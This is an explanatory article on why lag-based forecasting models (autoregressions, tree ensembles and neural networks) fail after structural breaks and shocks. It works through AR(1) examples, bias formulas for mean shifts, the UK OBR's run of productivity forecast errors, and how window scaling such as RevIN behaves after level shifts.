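# How lag-based forecasting models fail under structural breaks and sudden shocks

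## Lag-based models, shocks and structural breaks

Time-series forecasting predicts later values of a quantity from measurements at regular intervals, such as monthly unemployment, weekly sales or hourly electricity demand. Many methods need little more than the series itself. They fit a relation between each value and the values shortly before it, then use that relation to predict later values. An earlier value used as an input is called a lag. In a monthly series, for example, lag 12 is the value from twelve months before. A lag-based model is any fitted model whose main inputs are lags, whether it is a linear equation, a set of decision trees or a neural network.

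These models need few resources and forecast well while the future resembles the past, but they do badly when a war, a lockdown or a new law moves the series in a way that its history did not indicate. Economists were raising this problem by the 1940s. In 1947 Lawrence Klein asked whether an econometrician should forecast wartime employment by substituting into "equations of peacetime behavior patterns". *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) quotes this passage alongside a warning from October 1941 that the economic relations of 1935–39 might no longer exist.

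### From a series to a table of lags

Suppose an analyst has six monthly values, from January to June: 10.0, 11.0, 10.5, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.4. To forecast from three lags, the analyst gives each month a row, with the three preceding values as inputs and the month's own value as the target.

| Month | Lag 3 | Lag 2 | Lag 1 | Target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | 10.0 | 11.0 | 10.5 | 9.6 |
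| May | 11.0 | 10.5 | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| June | 10.5 | 9.6 | 9.9 | 10.4 |
| July | 9.6 | 9.9 | 10.4 | to forecast |

January, February and March have no rows because some of their lags would fall before the series starts. June is the forecast origin, the last date whose data the forecast may use.

Tables used in practice have the same structure but are larger. *Lagged features for time series forecasting*, a worked example from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, uses 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals. The inputs include the counts from the previous three hours and from the same hour a day and a week earlier, along with running means, maxima and minima. The longest lag is 169 hours, so the table loses its first 169 rows and keeps 17,210.

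Models differ in the rule that turns a row into a forecast. An autoregression of order one, or AR(1), uses only the lag 1 column. It multiplies last month's value by a coefficient and adds a constant. A regression tree splits the rows at thresholds and forecasts the average target of each group. Fitted to the three complete rows above, a tree might split lag 1 at 10.2. The May and June rows fall below the threshold, and their targets average 10.15. Only the April row is above it, with a target of 9.6. July's lag 1 is 10.4, so this tree forecasts 9.6. A gradient-boosted model adds up many such trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones.

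The textbook chapter *Neural network models* explains that a neural network can take the same lag columns as a linear autoregression. A simple network computes several weighted sums of the lags, applies a nonlinear function to each (often one that replaces negative numbers with zero) and combines the results using another set of weights. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce errors on rows with known targets.

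The input window, the stretch of recent observations that a model reads, varies widely in length. *SynForecast* (Sprangers, Challu and colleagues, 2026) gave LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, and NHITS, a neural network, the same windows of 18 observations for monthly data and 48 for hourly data. Chronos-2, a large forecaster pretrained on many series, accepts up to 8,192 observations. The length matters after a break. When *SynForecast* added one level shift to simulated monthly series, a shift older than 18 months hardly changed the errors of NHITS, while a shift inside its window raised them strongly.

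Once training ends, the coefficients, thresholds and weights stay fixed until someone refits the model. Until then, new information can affect the forecast only through the model's inputs.

### The AR(1) and its forecasts

The AR(1) is simple enough to follow by hand. Its equation is

y(t) = c + r·y(t−1) + e(t),

where y(t) is the value in month t, c is a constant, r is the lag coefficient and e(t) is a disturbance that averages zero and that the past does not predict. Throughout the running example c = 2 and r = 0.8. If last month's value was 10 and no disturbance arrives, this month's is 2 + 0.8·10 = 10 again. That resting point is the equilibrium mean, c/(1−r), here 2/0.2. It exists as long as r lies between −1 and 1.

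A one-step forecast predicts the month after the forecast origin. If the last value was 6, the forecast is 2 + 0.8·6 = 6.8. A multi-step forecast predicts later months, whose lags have not been observed yet. The usual method substitutes earlier forecasts for the missing lags, which gives 2 + 0.8·6.8 = 7.44 for the second month and 7.95 for the third. In general, the forecast h months ahead is 10 + 0.8^h·(y(T) − 10), where y(T) is the value at the origin and 10 is the mean. The gap to the mean shrinks by a fifth each month, so distant forecasts are all close to 10. Some models avoid feeding forecasts back in by fitting a separate equation for each horizon or by producing the whole path at once.

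Two error measures recur in the literature. The mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between outcome and forecast, so a single miss of 4 weighs as much as sixteen misses of 1. The mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, which Hyndman and Koehler (2005), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed as the standard for comparisons across series, divides the average absolute error by the average absolute error of a naive rule on the training data. The naive rule repeats the last value or, in the seasonal form, the value one season earlier:

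MASE = (mean of |y(t) − forecast| over the forecast period) / (mean of |y(t) − y(t−m)| over the training period),

with m = 1 for the plain form and m = 12 for monthly data with a yearly pattern. A MASE of 3 means errors three times as large as the naive rule made in training. The denominator comes from before the forecast origin, so after a break the measure sets turbulent months against a calm yardstick. A high MASE in such a period need not mean that the naive rule would have done better.

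### What the fitted relation takes for granted

Lag-based forecasting assumes that the relation between past values and the next one stays as it was in training. Castle and colleagues trace this assumption to the traditional theory of economic forecasting, which supposes that the model represents the process well and that the structure of the economy stays roughly unchanged over the forecast horizon. Under those conditions, the best model of the past is also the natural model for the future, and its errors should be about as large out of sample as in sample.

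Forecast failure occurs when a model's errors are much worse than its fit to past data led its users to expect. A crude model of a stable series forecasts poorly but does not fail in this sense, because its errors were also large before the forecast origin and users could expect them to continue. Castle and colleagues show that leaving relevant variables out of a regression does not bias its forecasts as long as the means of the data stay constant. The omission makes the forecasts less precise, by an amount already visible in the fit.

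A British example shows how the relation between output and unemployment can change. In 1991–92 output fell by 2% and unemployment rose from 7% to 10%. In 2008–09 output fell by 6%, yet unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%. A model relating unemployment to output growth, estimated on data from 1990 to 2008, forecast a large rise that did not come. A model that used the gap between real interest rates and growth did far better over the same years, because interest rates had fallen steeply. A dramatic period does not change every relation, so whether a model fails depends on whether the relation it uses has changed.

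### Shocks and breaks

An exogenous shock is a disturbance from outside the model that cannot be inferred from the past values of the series, and it may be temporary. A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates the data, whether in its mean, its variance or its dependence on lags. One event can be both, as when a war destroys a port and trade never returns to its former level.

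The table below shows five events that occur in month 1 of the running example. The series stays at 10 until then. In the first four rows, all other disturbances are zero. In the last row, the disturbances are −4, +3, +5 and −2, as might happen after their standard deviation rises from 1 to 4.

| Event in month 1 | Month 0 | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Right forecast for month 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
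| Measurement outlier | 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Shock that fades through the lags | 10 | 6 | 6.8 | 7.44 | 7.95 | 6.8 |
| Location shift to a mean of 6 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Lag coefficient falls to 0.4 | 10 | 6 | 4.4 | 3.76 | 3.50 | 4.4 |
| Larger variance | 10 | 6 | 9.8 | 14.84 | 11.87 | 6.8, with a wider interval |

An additive outlier is a measurement error, such as a clerk typing 6 when the true value is 10. It has no effect on later months. An innovation outlier is a real shock whose effect fades over time. If a strike cuts the figure for month 1 by 4, and each month carries over 80% of the previous month's shortfall, then 80% of the original shortfall remains in month 2 and 64% in month 3. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) credits the distinction to a 1972 paper by Fox.

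Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, adopted two further outlier types from earlier work, the level shift and the temporary change. The effect of a temporary change dies out at a rate that does not depend on the lag coefficient. They also showed that how long an innovation outlier's effect lasts depends on the series. The effect eventually vanishes when the lag coefficient is below one, as here, but it permanently changes the level of some series without a fixed mean.

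A location shift is a structural break that moves the long-run mean to a new level. In the table, the whole series drops by 4 at once, as when a shop loses a fixed group of customers. If only the constant c falls, from 2 to 1.2, the equilibrium mean again becomes 6, but the series declines gradually toward it, through 9.2, 8.56 and 8.05. Castle and colleagues expect the gradual version to be more common in economic data. In both versions, an unrevised AR(1) keeps forecasting too high every month.

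A change in the lag coefficient r alters how strongly each month depends on the one before. If r falls from 0.8 to 0.4 while c stays at 2, the equilibrium mean also falls, from 10 to 3.33, so the series keeps falling after month 1. If c rises to 6 at the same time, the mean stays at 10 and a series already there does not move. The change then shows only after the next shock, when the series recovers more quickly.

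If the variance of the disturbances increases, the equation still holds and the right forecast for month 2 remains 6.8, but the range around it widens. A 95% interval that used to run from about 4.8 to 8.8 should now run from about −1.0 to 14.6. Hansen's lecture notes, *Structural Breaks* (2012), give a real example of the opposite change, in which the error variance of a forecasting regression for US GDP fell from 14.8 before 1983 to 4.9 afterwards.

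Larger disturbances also raise the squared errors of a model whose coefficients are still correct. Casini and Perron (2018) therefore caution in *Structural Breaks in Time Series* that forecast failure is not always a reason to abandon a model.

### One observation, several explanations

In month 1 the five rows are identical, with a value of 6, a forecast of 10 and an error of −4. Chen and Liu proved that at the last observation of a series, the estimated size of the effect equals the forecast error for all four types of outlier, so an analyst cannot tell the types apart from the data. No other statistic would help, because the types differ only in what happens afterwards.

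The unamended AR(1) forecasts 6.8 for month 2, whatever the cause of the 6. That forecast should be raised to 10 if the 6 was a typing error and lowered to 6 if it was a location shift. Castle and colleagues point out that corrections for a measurement error and for a break work in opposite directions, so a wrong diagnosis makes the forecast worse than no correction. In the running example, mistaking either one for the other makes the forecast miss by 4, whereas the unamended forecast misses by 0.8 after a location shift and by 3.2 after a typing error.

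The ambiguity matters most at the forecast origin, where the doubtful value is lag 1 for the next forecast. In a second paper, *Forecasting time series with outliers*, Chen and Liu (1993) found that statistical procedures may have too little information to identify the type of an outlier at or near the origin. They therefore argued for combining the model with judgement. A forecaster may be able to find out from the statistical office whether the 6 is a misprint, which is information the series does not contain.

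A typing error is usually clear by the next month, when the value is near 10 instead of 6.8. A fading shock and a location shift take much longer to tell apart. After month 1, the old equation's forecasts are right on average if the shock is fading, but too high by 0.8 a month if the location has shifted. With disturbances of standard deviation 1, it takes about six more months for the average error under a location shift to reach two standard errors from zero.

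## Why a shift in the mean causes repeated errors

When the mean of the running example fell from 10 to 6, every later one-step forecast from the unrevised AR(1) was too high by 0.8. A short formula gives this error and the larger ones at longer horizons, and shows why new observations do not remove them.

### The size of the error

Let m be the old equilibrium mean and m* the new one. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, write the AR(1) in deviations from its mean:

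y(t) − m = r·(y(t−1) − m) + e(t).

This is the earlier equation with c = m·(1 − r). As before, the forecast made at origin T for h months ahead is

m + r^h·(y(T) − m).

Now suppose the mean has moved to m* while r has stayed the same. The series closes its gap to m* instead, and its expected value h months ahead is

m* + r^h·(y(T) − m*).

Subtract the forecast from the expected outcome. The two terms in y(T) cancel, which leaves

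expected error = (1 − r^h)·(m* − m).

This expression does not include the date or the latest value, so the bias at a given horizon is the same at every forecast origin after the shift until someone changes the model. One step ahead, the bias equals the change in the constant c. As the horizon h grows, the bias approaches the whole change in the mean.

In the running example, suppose the constant falls from 2 to 1 while r stays at 0.8. The mean falls from 10 to 5, and the expected path of the series is 10, 9, 8.2, 7.56, 7.05 and so on. The table compares that path with forecasts from the old equation.

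| Origin (month) | Expected value at origin | Forecast, 1 month ahead | Expected outcome | Error | Forecast, 4 months ahead | Expected outcome | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 9 | −1 | 10 | 7.05 | −2.95 |
| 1 | 9 | 9.2 | 8.2 | −1 | 9.59 | 6.64 | −2.95 |
| 2 | 8.2 | 8.56 | 7.56 | −1 | 9.26 | 6.31 | −2.95 |
| 3 | 7.56 | 8.05 | 7.05 | −1 | 9.00 | 6.05 | −2.95 |
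| 12 | 5.34 | 6.27 | 5.27 | −1 | 8.09 | 5.14 | −2.95 |

One-month-ahead forecasts are too high by 1 on average, which is hard to notice in any single month because the disturbances have a standard deviation of 1. Even so, this bias doubles the mean squared error from 1 to 2. For forecasts four months ahead, bias raises the mean squared error from 2.3 to 11.0. Forecasts for a year ahead are too high by 4.66 on average, nearly the whole fall in the mean.

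The lag coefficient determines how much the shift affects short-horizon forecast errors. For the same fall of 5 in the mean, the one-step error is −4 if r is 0.2 but only −0.25 if r is 0.95. One-step forecasts of a very persistent series can therefore stay fairly accurate long after forecasts at distant horizons have become badly wrong.

### Why fresh lags do not help

By month 12, the series and lag 1 are both near 5. These low inputs bring the forecasts down, but never far enough, because the old equation still closes a fifth of the gap to 10 each month. From a value of 5, it forecasts 6, then 6.8, 7.44 and 7.95. A month later the series is still near 5, and the equation produces the same climb again.

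These forecast paths stick out on one side like spines when plotted over the actual series. Castle and Hendry call this a hedgehog graph in *Can Economists Forecast the Future?* and show examples for UK productivity and euro-area core inflation.

Adding more lags does not fix the problem. If the coefficients of an AR(p) add up to s, its expected one-step error after a location shift is (1 − s)·(m* − m). This error is zero only when s equals one, and then the model has no fixed mean to return to. A forecast that repeats the last value has this property. In the example, its expected errors are −1, −0.8, −0.64 and so on, shrinking to zero as the series settles. Differencing and several other remedies are based on the same idea.

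### Why a bad model need not fail and a good one can

Repeated errors on one side look like the mark of a poor model, one that lacks some important variable. Michael Clements and David Hendry argued in work from 1998 and 1999 that this diagnosis is usually wrong. Their argument, as the 2016 overview by Castle and colleagues presents it, begins with a series that depends on several inputs:

y(t) = θ + b1·(z1(t−1) − k1) + … + bN·(zN(t−1) − kN) + e(t).

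Here θ is the mean of y, each z is an input, each k is that input's mean and each b is a coefficient. Every bracket averages zero, so a forecaster who is unaware of zN and omits it still correctly forecasts θ on average.

Omitting a variable makes forecasts less precise, by an amount already visible in the fit. If the missing term has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to the other inputs, it raises the standard deviation of the errors from 1 to 1.41. Omitting a variable can even improve forecasts when its coefficient is close to zero, because this avoids the error of estimating the coefficient.

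Even in a stationary world, where means and variances stay constant, a model without a constant term gives biased forecasts if θ is not zero. And if a model's errors are correlated from month to month, the usual formulas can understate its standard errors, so a test can indicate failure when nothing has changed. Forecasters normally deal with this correlation by adding lags.

Even a forecaster who knows the exact process, including every input and coefficient, will miss by θ* − θ on average if θ moves to θ* at the forecast origin. Her forecasts will keep missing until she changes her value for θ. If θ stays the same and only the coefficients b change, her forecasts become less precise but remain right on average. Castle and colleagues extend this result to shifts in the inputs' means, but there it holds only if she also starts measuring each input from its new mean.

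A good fit to past data is therefore weak evidence that a model will forecast well after a break. Castle and colleagues point out that variables that cause y always forecast it better than variables that don't, provided the model matches the process that generates the data. When the model is wrong and the mean has shifted, the non-causal variables can forecast better.

A model can still leave out a variable for decades with little loss of accuracy, then forecast badly when that variable's mean shifts and moves the mean of y with it. The British unemployment forecasts that ignored the fall in interest rates after 2008 are an example. In that sense, a model that matched the process at every date, including those after the break, would never fail.

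### Series that move together

Many economic series grow over time and have no fixed mean, yet keep a stable distance from another series. Household spending and household income are an example. Economists call such series cointegrated, and they forecast them with equilibrium-correction models, in which growth speeds up or slows down to restore the usual distance. In plain notation, with a single gap,

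growth of x(t) = g + a·(gap(t−1) − k) + e(t),

where g is average growth, k is the normal gap and a is a negative number that sets the speed of correction. If g moves to g* and k to k*, the expected one-step error of the old model is

(g* − g) − a·(k* − k).

Suppose households normally spend 10% less than their income, so that k is −10, and a is −0.2 per quarter. They then become permanently more cautious and spend 15% less. With growth unchanged, the expected error is 0.2·(−5), or −1. After spending has settled at its new level, it is still 5 points below the old model's mean, so the model adds a percentage point of catch-up growth to every quarterly forecast. The AR(1) is the special case in which x is itself the gap, g is zero and a is −(1 − r).

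Omitted variables do not enter this formula either, as long as their means stay constant. The same bias arises even when the forecaster uses the exact pre-break equations. The two parts could cancel, but Castle and colleagues think this is unlikely.

Castle and Hendry put most widely used forecasting models in this class. It includes ordinary regressions, autoregressions and vector autoregressions (VARs), which regress each of several series on past values of all of them. It also includes the standard models of financial volatility, in which variance returns to a fixed level.

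### Breaks that leave the mean alone

Pesaran and Timmermann (2003), in *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*, approached the question from the other side and asked which breaks do not bias forecasts. They considered an AR(p) with a single break and a forecaster who fits one equation, with a constant, to a sample that spans it. They proved that the one-step forecast errors average zero even if the lag coefficients or the variance of the disturbances changed, on three conditions:

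- The disturbances are distributed symmetrically around zero, with finite means and variances.
- The expected absolute forecast error is finite.
- The mean of the series is the same before and after the break.

The proof that forecast errors average zero compares any history of disturbances with the same history with every sign reversed. Reversing the signs reflects the series about its mean, leaves the estimated lag coefficients unchanged, and changes the sign of the forecast error. If the disturbances are distributed symmetrically, both histories are equally likely, so their errors cancel in the average. If the mean has shifted, reversing the signs no longer reflects the series about a single mean, and the errors generally don't average zero. The symmetry condition excludes some series, such as electricity prices with occasional large upward spikes.

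A second result in the paper shows how the errors in the two estimates offset each other. In the earlier break, r fell to 0.4, c rose to 6 and the mean stayed at 10. A forecaster who fits one equation to data from both before and after the break might get a lag coefficient of 0.6 on average, which is 0.2 too high. The estimated constant is then 4 instead of 6, too low by 10 times as much. If the last value is 10, the forecast is 4 + 0.6·10, which is still 10.

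This holds on average across all possible last values, but a forecaster always knows the last value. Pesaran and Timmermann show that forecasts can be biased once that value is taken into account. From a last value of 12, the equation above forecasts 11.2 when the correct forecast is 10.8. From 8, it forecasts 8.8 instead of 9.2. Because the series is above its mean about as often as below it, the forecasts are not persistently too high or too low. The errors are also small. Even the old equation, with r still at 0.8, would have a mean squared error of only 1.19 after this break, compared with 2 after the constant fell from 2 to 1.

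Castle, Doornik and Hendry reach a similar conclusion for longer horizons. They split the forecast error into nine terms, covering changes in the parameters, errors in estimating them and new disturbances. When the mean shifts within the sample, three terms have a non-zero average. One is the change in the mean, another comes from misestimating the old mean, and the third comes from the distance between the series at the forecast origin and its new mean. All three average zero if the lag coefficient changes but the mean does not.

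### When a changed lag coefficient moves the mean

In the Pesaran–Timmermann example, the mean stayed at 10 only because the constant, c, rose from 2 to 6 when r changed. In a real economy c may not adjust this way, and then a change in r usually moves the mean, c/(1 − r). Castle and colleagues call this an induced shift. They call it a direct shift when c changes and r does not.

The mean is c/(1 − r), so a change in r can shift it substantially. When c is 2, a rise in r from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the mean from 10 to 20. The mean stays the same only when c is zero. Subtracting the sample average before fitting does not avoid the problem, because the true mean still shifts.

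The error formula now needs a second term. With r* as the new lag coefficient,

expected error = (1 − r^h)·(m* − m) + (r*^h − r^h)·(y(T) − m*).

The first term is the familiar one, and the second depends on how far the series still is from its new mean. In the earlier case where a fall in r to 0.4 lowered the mean to 3.33, the old equation's expected one-step errors are −4, −2.4, −1.76 and −1.50, then level off at −1.33. Unlike the constant error of −1 after the direct shift, these errors start large and shrink, which could mislead a forecaster into thinking the problem is going away.

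The same thing happens with other inputs. If a model includes a variable whose average is not zero, a change in that variable's coefficient moves the mean of the series being forecast unless a change in the constant offsets it. Coefficient breaks that leave forecasts unbiased are therefore a rather special case. The theorems about them are correct, but a forecaster who learns that a coefficient has changed should suspect that the mean has too.

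### A run of errors in official forecasts

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the UK government's official economic forecasts. Its forecasts of productivity, measured as output per hour worked, are a well-documented case of repeated errors in the same direction. According to the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025), mean productivity growth fell from 2.1% a year between 1998 and 2007 to 0.6% between 2010 and 2019, and then to 0.4% between 2020 and 2024.

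The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2017) compared actual productivity growth with eight forecasts, made in June 2010 and each March from 2011 to 2017. Growth fell short of all eight. In March 2015 the OBR expected output per hour to rise by 5.2% between the end of 2014 and the middle of 2017, but it did not rise. If each forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the others, all eight would miss in the same direction about once in 128 tries.

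This pattern was not visible in total output. The same eight forecasts underestimated GDP growth four times, overestimated it three times and matched it once, because employment grew faster than forecast each time and made up for the weak productivity.

Until March 2016 the OBR assumed that productivity growth would return to its pre-crisis average by the last year of the forecast. It then lowered that assumption in stages. The table shows some of the main reductions.

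| Forecast | Assumed growth of output per hour by the end of the forecast | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before March 2016 | 2.2% a year | Return to the pre-crisis average |
| March 2016 | 2.0% | Average of the pre-crisis and post-crisis periods |
| November 2016 | 1.8% | Weaker investment after the Brexit vote |
| March 2025 | 1.3% | About halfway between the pre-crisis and post-crisis averages |
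| November 2025 | 1.0% | Weakness more likely to be structural |

Even the last figure is above the average of any period since the financial crisis in the OBR's comparison, though the OBR gives reasons to expect some recovery, including the use of artificial intelligence.

In *Improving Forecasting Accuracy at the OBR*, a submission to Parliament, Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2026) use the formula above to explain the OBR's forecasting record. They treat a one-equation autoregression as a simplified version of the OBR's large system and argue that forecasts from both keep returning to an old mean. They also compare the OBR's forecasts with those from a simple rule that smooths over the previous two years. On data to 2025, the two did about equally well up to roughly ten quarters ahead, after which the OBR's forecasts fell increasingly behind. This fits their explanation if the bias grows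 with the horizon. Their companion article, *Why does the OBR keep making large forecasting errors?* (2026), adds that a shift can alter many equations in such a system at once, which makes the system slow to repair.

*The Missing Link*, a note from the British economic research institute NIESR, also attributes the errors mainly to an expected return to the mean growth rate, and says that most other forecasters made the same mistake. Similarly, according to the OBR's 2017 report, productivity growth in 2015 and 2016 was below the OECD's November 2014 forecasts in all seven G7 economies.

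### Judgement and revised data

The OBR does not run an AR(1), and its productivity assumption rested partly on its staff's judgement that whatever was holding productivity back would prove temporary. David Miles, a member of the committee responsible for the forecasts, defended this approach in evidence for the Treasury Committee's *The OBR* (2026). He counted five downgrades since 2010 and said it made sense to wait for clearer evidence each time, partly because a change in the OBR's view affects taxes and spending in a way that a private forecaster's does not.

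This objection weakens the claim that the model caused the errors, but the arithmetic is the same whether an equation or a committee keeps the mean at its old value. Miles's case for waiting rests on the difficulty of telling a fading shock from a location shift, but waiting leads to more errors if the mean has shifted. In the running example, after the constant falls from 2 to 1, the average one-step error takes about four months to reach two standard errors from zero. A forecaster who waits that long issues four more four-month-ahead forecasts, each too high by about 3 on average.

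Data revisions are a bigger complication, because the forecasters did not have the figures by which others now judge them. Productivity is output divided by hours, and statisticians revise both. The OBR's 2025 outlook says that earlier versions of the data showed productivity growth apparently recovering after the pandemic towards the rate it had assumed. In *Trend setters*, Christensen and Thwaites (2025) show how uncertain even one year's growth can be. Official figures showed productivity falling by 0.5% over the four quarters to mid-2025, while their own estimate, which relies heavily on tax records, showed it rising by 1.6%, a difference larger than the trend growth rate under debate.

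Still, they considered a downgrade of the old assumption overdue. The official level of employment had become roughly accurate by 2025, so stronger recent growth implied weaker growth earlier, and total growth since the pandemic was as poor as before. Castle, Hendry and Martinez also gave their simple rule only the data available at the time of each forecast, so hindsight in the data cannot explain why it did better at long horizons.

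The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) also explains that its central forecasts assume no further shocks, good or bad, so some misses are unavoidable. This is a fair defence for the pandemic and the 2022 energy crisis, which nobody could have predicted from past productivity. It is weaker for the eight forecasts from 2010 to 2017, which were all too high and came before both shocks.

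## Why trees and neural networks underestimate sudden changes

An AR(1) model's forecasts stay wrong after a location shift because its equation contains the old mean. Decision trees and neural networks have no such equation and can fit far more complicated relations between past and future values, but they usually forecast too small a change when a series jumps, and their errors often persist for some time. Part of this underestimate comes from the training objective, and even a perfect model with the same inputs would share it. The rest depends on how each type of model turns its inputs into a forecast.

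### The best forecast of a rare fall

Most forecasting models minimise squared error in training. Suppose a series normally stays the same from one month to the next but has a 1% chance each month of falling by 40, and nothing in its past indicates when. If the forecast change is f, the expected squared error is

0.99·f² + 0.01·(f + 40)² = 15.84 + (f + 0.4)².

The expected squared error is smallest when f is −0.4, the average of the possible changes weighted by their probabilities. A forecast of no change is almost as good, with an expected squared error of 16. A forecast of −40 has an expected squared error of 1,584 because it is wrong in 99 months out of 100. The best available model therefore forecasts a fall of 0.4 every month and misses by 39.6 when the fall of 40 comes.

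The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the conditional mean, the average outcome over all cases with the same inputs. Training on absolute error would not help here, because the model would then forecast the median outcome, which is no change. Better inputs would help, but only if they are very informative. A warning sign that raised the chance of a fall of 40 to 50% would move the best forecast to −20, which is wrong by 20 whether the fall comes or not.

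A fitted model also has to estimate the 1% chance of a fall from its training data. A sample of 200 monthly rows contains two such falls on average, and has a 13% chance of containing none. Zhang, Chen and Wang (2026) argue in *L-Drive* that because stable stretches supply most of a neural network's training examples, minimising the average error favours forecasts that continue the current pattern.

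The same averaging continues after the fall. Suppose three quarters of the sharp falls in the training data were misprints or one-month closures that reversed the next month, and the rest lasted. After a fall of 40, the conditional mean is a rise of 30. If this fall lasts, the forecast is 30 too high. Even a flexible model cannot distinguish a misprint from a location shift at this point, so its forecast lies between the two outcomes.

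### Averages stored in leaves

A regression tree is also limited because it can forecast only the averages stored in its leaves, which are groups of training rows. Suppose an analyst fits a small tree to a long history of the running example (c = 2, r = 0.8, mean 10), and the tree splits lag 1 at 9 and 11.

| Leaf | Average lag 1 in training | Average target, used as the forecast | Average change |
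| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lag 1 below 9 | 8.0 | 8.4 | +0.4 |
| Lag 1 from 9 to 11 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| Lag 1 above 11 | 12.0 | 11.6 | −0.4 |

Now the constant falls from 2 to 1 and the series settles near 5. Lag 1 is below 9 every month, so the tree always forecasts 8.4, which is 3.4 too high. The old AR(1) forecasts 6, which is only 1 too high. If the mean had fallen to 2, the AR(1) would forecast 3.6, but the tree would still forecast 8.4.

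A larger tree has more leaves, but they divide only the range that the training data cover. As *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) explains, the candidate thresholds lie midway between neighbouring training samples, so there is no split beyond the outermost ones. A random forest, which averages many trees fitted to random resamples of the data, has the same limit. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) writes its forecast as

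w1·y1 + w2·y2 + … + wn·yn,

where the y's are the training targets and the weights are never negative and add up to one. Such an average cannot be lower than the lowest target or higher than the highest. The paper's example is corn: a random forest cannot forecast a record harvest, even when the past trend suggests one.

Boosted ensembles add up their trees' outputs, so their forecasts can go somewhat outside the range of the training targets. Suppose a low lag 1 takes 3 off a forecast of 10, a low lag 12 takes off another 3, and the two were never low together in training. When both are low, the forecast is 4, which may be lower than any training target. But each tree's output is constant beyond its outermost thresholds, so the sum is too. Once every lag is below its lowest threshold, a further fall in the series doesn't change the forecast.

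Trees have the same problem when values grow. *Improved Sales Forecasting using Trend and Seasonality Decomposition with LightGBM* (2023) uses 1,941 days of retail sales whose total trends upward, and handles the trend separately because trees cannot extend it. According to *From Tables to Time* (2025), forecasts from the pretrained model TabPFN-TS, which is not a tree model, also stay within or close to the range of the values supplied to it.

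A common remedy is to train the model on changes and add the forecast change to the last value. In the table, the bottom leaf then stores +0.4, so the forecast from 5 is 5.4, which is closer than the AR(1)'s forecast. The model can then follow the series to any level. The range limit now applies to changes, so a forest still cannot forecast a monthly fall larger than any in its training data. The model is also more sensitive to bad data. If the 5 was a misprint for 10, the original tree's forecast of 8.4 was much better than 5.4.

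Another remedy is to fit a linear regression in each leaf. In the running example, the regression in the bottom leaf would be close to 2 + 0.8·(lag 1), which gives 6 from a last value of 5. This removes the flat region but brings back the AR(1)'s bias of 1, because the intercept still reflects the old mean. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) takes a related approach, using boosted trees to set the parameters of a time-series model, which then produces the forecast. The parameters may stay within their training range, but they multiply the current lags, so the forecasts can go beyond the range of the training values.

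### A network's window and its scaling

A neural network's output, unlike a tree's, can keep changing beyond the range of the training data. How the network responds to a level shift depends largely on which observations are in the input window and how the analyst scales them.

Scaling alone can greatly change the forecast. Sprangers and colleagues trained a small network on synthetic series and used it to forecast real hourly data from the last 48 observations. They first scaled those observations by the mean and standard deviation of all the available history of each series. With 96 hours of history, the network's error was 2.4 times that of a seasonal naive forecast, and with the full history it was 5.4 times, although the network received the same 48 observations in both cases. When they scaled each window by its own mean and standard deviation instead, the ratio stayed near 2.

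Scaling by the window is now the usual choice. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022) proposed the standard method in *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift*, and *NoRIN* (2026) describes it as nearly universal in modern forecasting networks. The method, known as RevIN, has four main steps:

1. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of the input window.
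2. Subtract the mean from every value in the window and divide by the standard deviation.
3. Pass the scaled values through the network to get a scaled forecast.
4. Multiply that forecast by the standard deviation and add the mean back.

Suppose a series moves from 10 to 6 and stays there. Once the window contains only values near 6, step 2 centres them on zero, as it did with the values near 10. Step 4 then returns the forecast to the new level.

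The forecasts go wrong while the window includes data from both the old and new levels. The table below assumes a 12-month window, no disturbances, and a network that has learned to close a fifth of the gap to the window mean each month, as the AR(1) does with its fixed mean.

| Months of data at the new level | Window mean | Window median | Forecast for next month | Right forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
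| 1 | 9.67 | 10 | 6.73 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | 6.6 | 6 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | 6.4 | 6 |
| 9 | 7 | 6 | 6.2 | 6 |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

After six months the window mean is 8, a level the series has never been at. Forecasts for distant months approach 8 and are too high by almost 2. The sudden change also inflates the window's standard deviation to 2, so step 4 can exaggerate any seasonal swing in the scaled forecast. These distortions last until the old values have left the window. By comparison, the old AR(1) would indefinitely forecast 6.8 for the next month and nearly 10 for distant months.

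Six months after the step, the scaled window contains six values of +1 followed by six of −1. A network trained on many lasting steps could learn to forecast −1, which is 6 in the original units, instead of the window mean. If most steps in its training data soon reversed, squared-error training would push the forecast back up.

RevIN helps with many differences between training and test data. In *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026) trained the PatchTST network with different types of scaling and tested it on new dates and new users. For electricity use 24 steps ahead, the mean squared error was 61.2 without scaling, 23.6 with fixed scaling (one mean and standard deviation for the whole training set), and 0.93 with RevIN. Much of that gain may reflect differences in how much electricity customers use, since the test users were new. On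 road traffic, where levels differed little across users and dates, RevIN did slightly worse than fixed scaling, with an error of 7.3 against 6.5.

Berthelier and colleagues also distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in what follows them. RevIN can correct for a shift in the window's level, but not for a break after the forecast origin, when a window resembles earlier ones but is followed by different behavior. Subtracting the mean can also remove useful information. Hotel bookings are likely to stop rising when the hotel is nearly full, but after scaling, the window may look just like one from a half-empty hotel.

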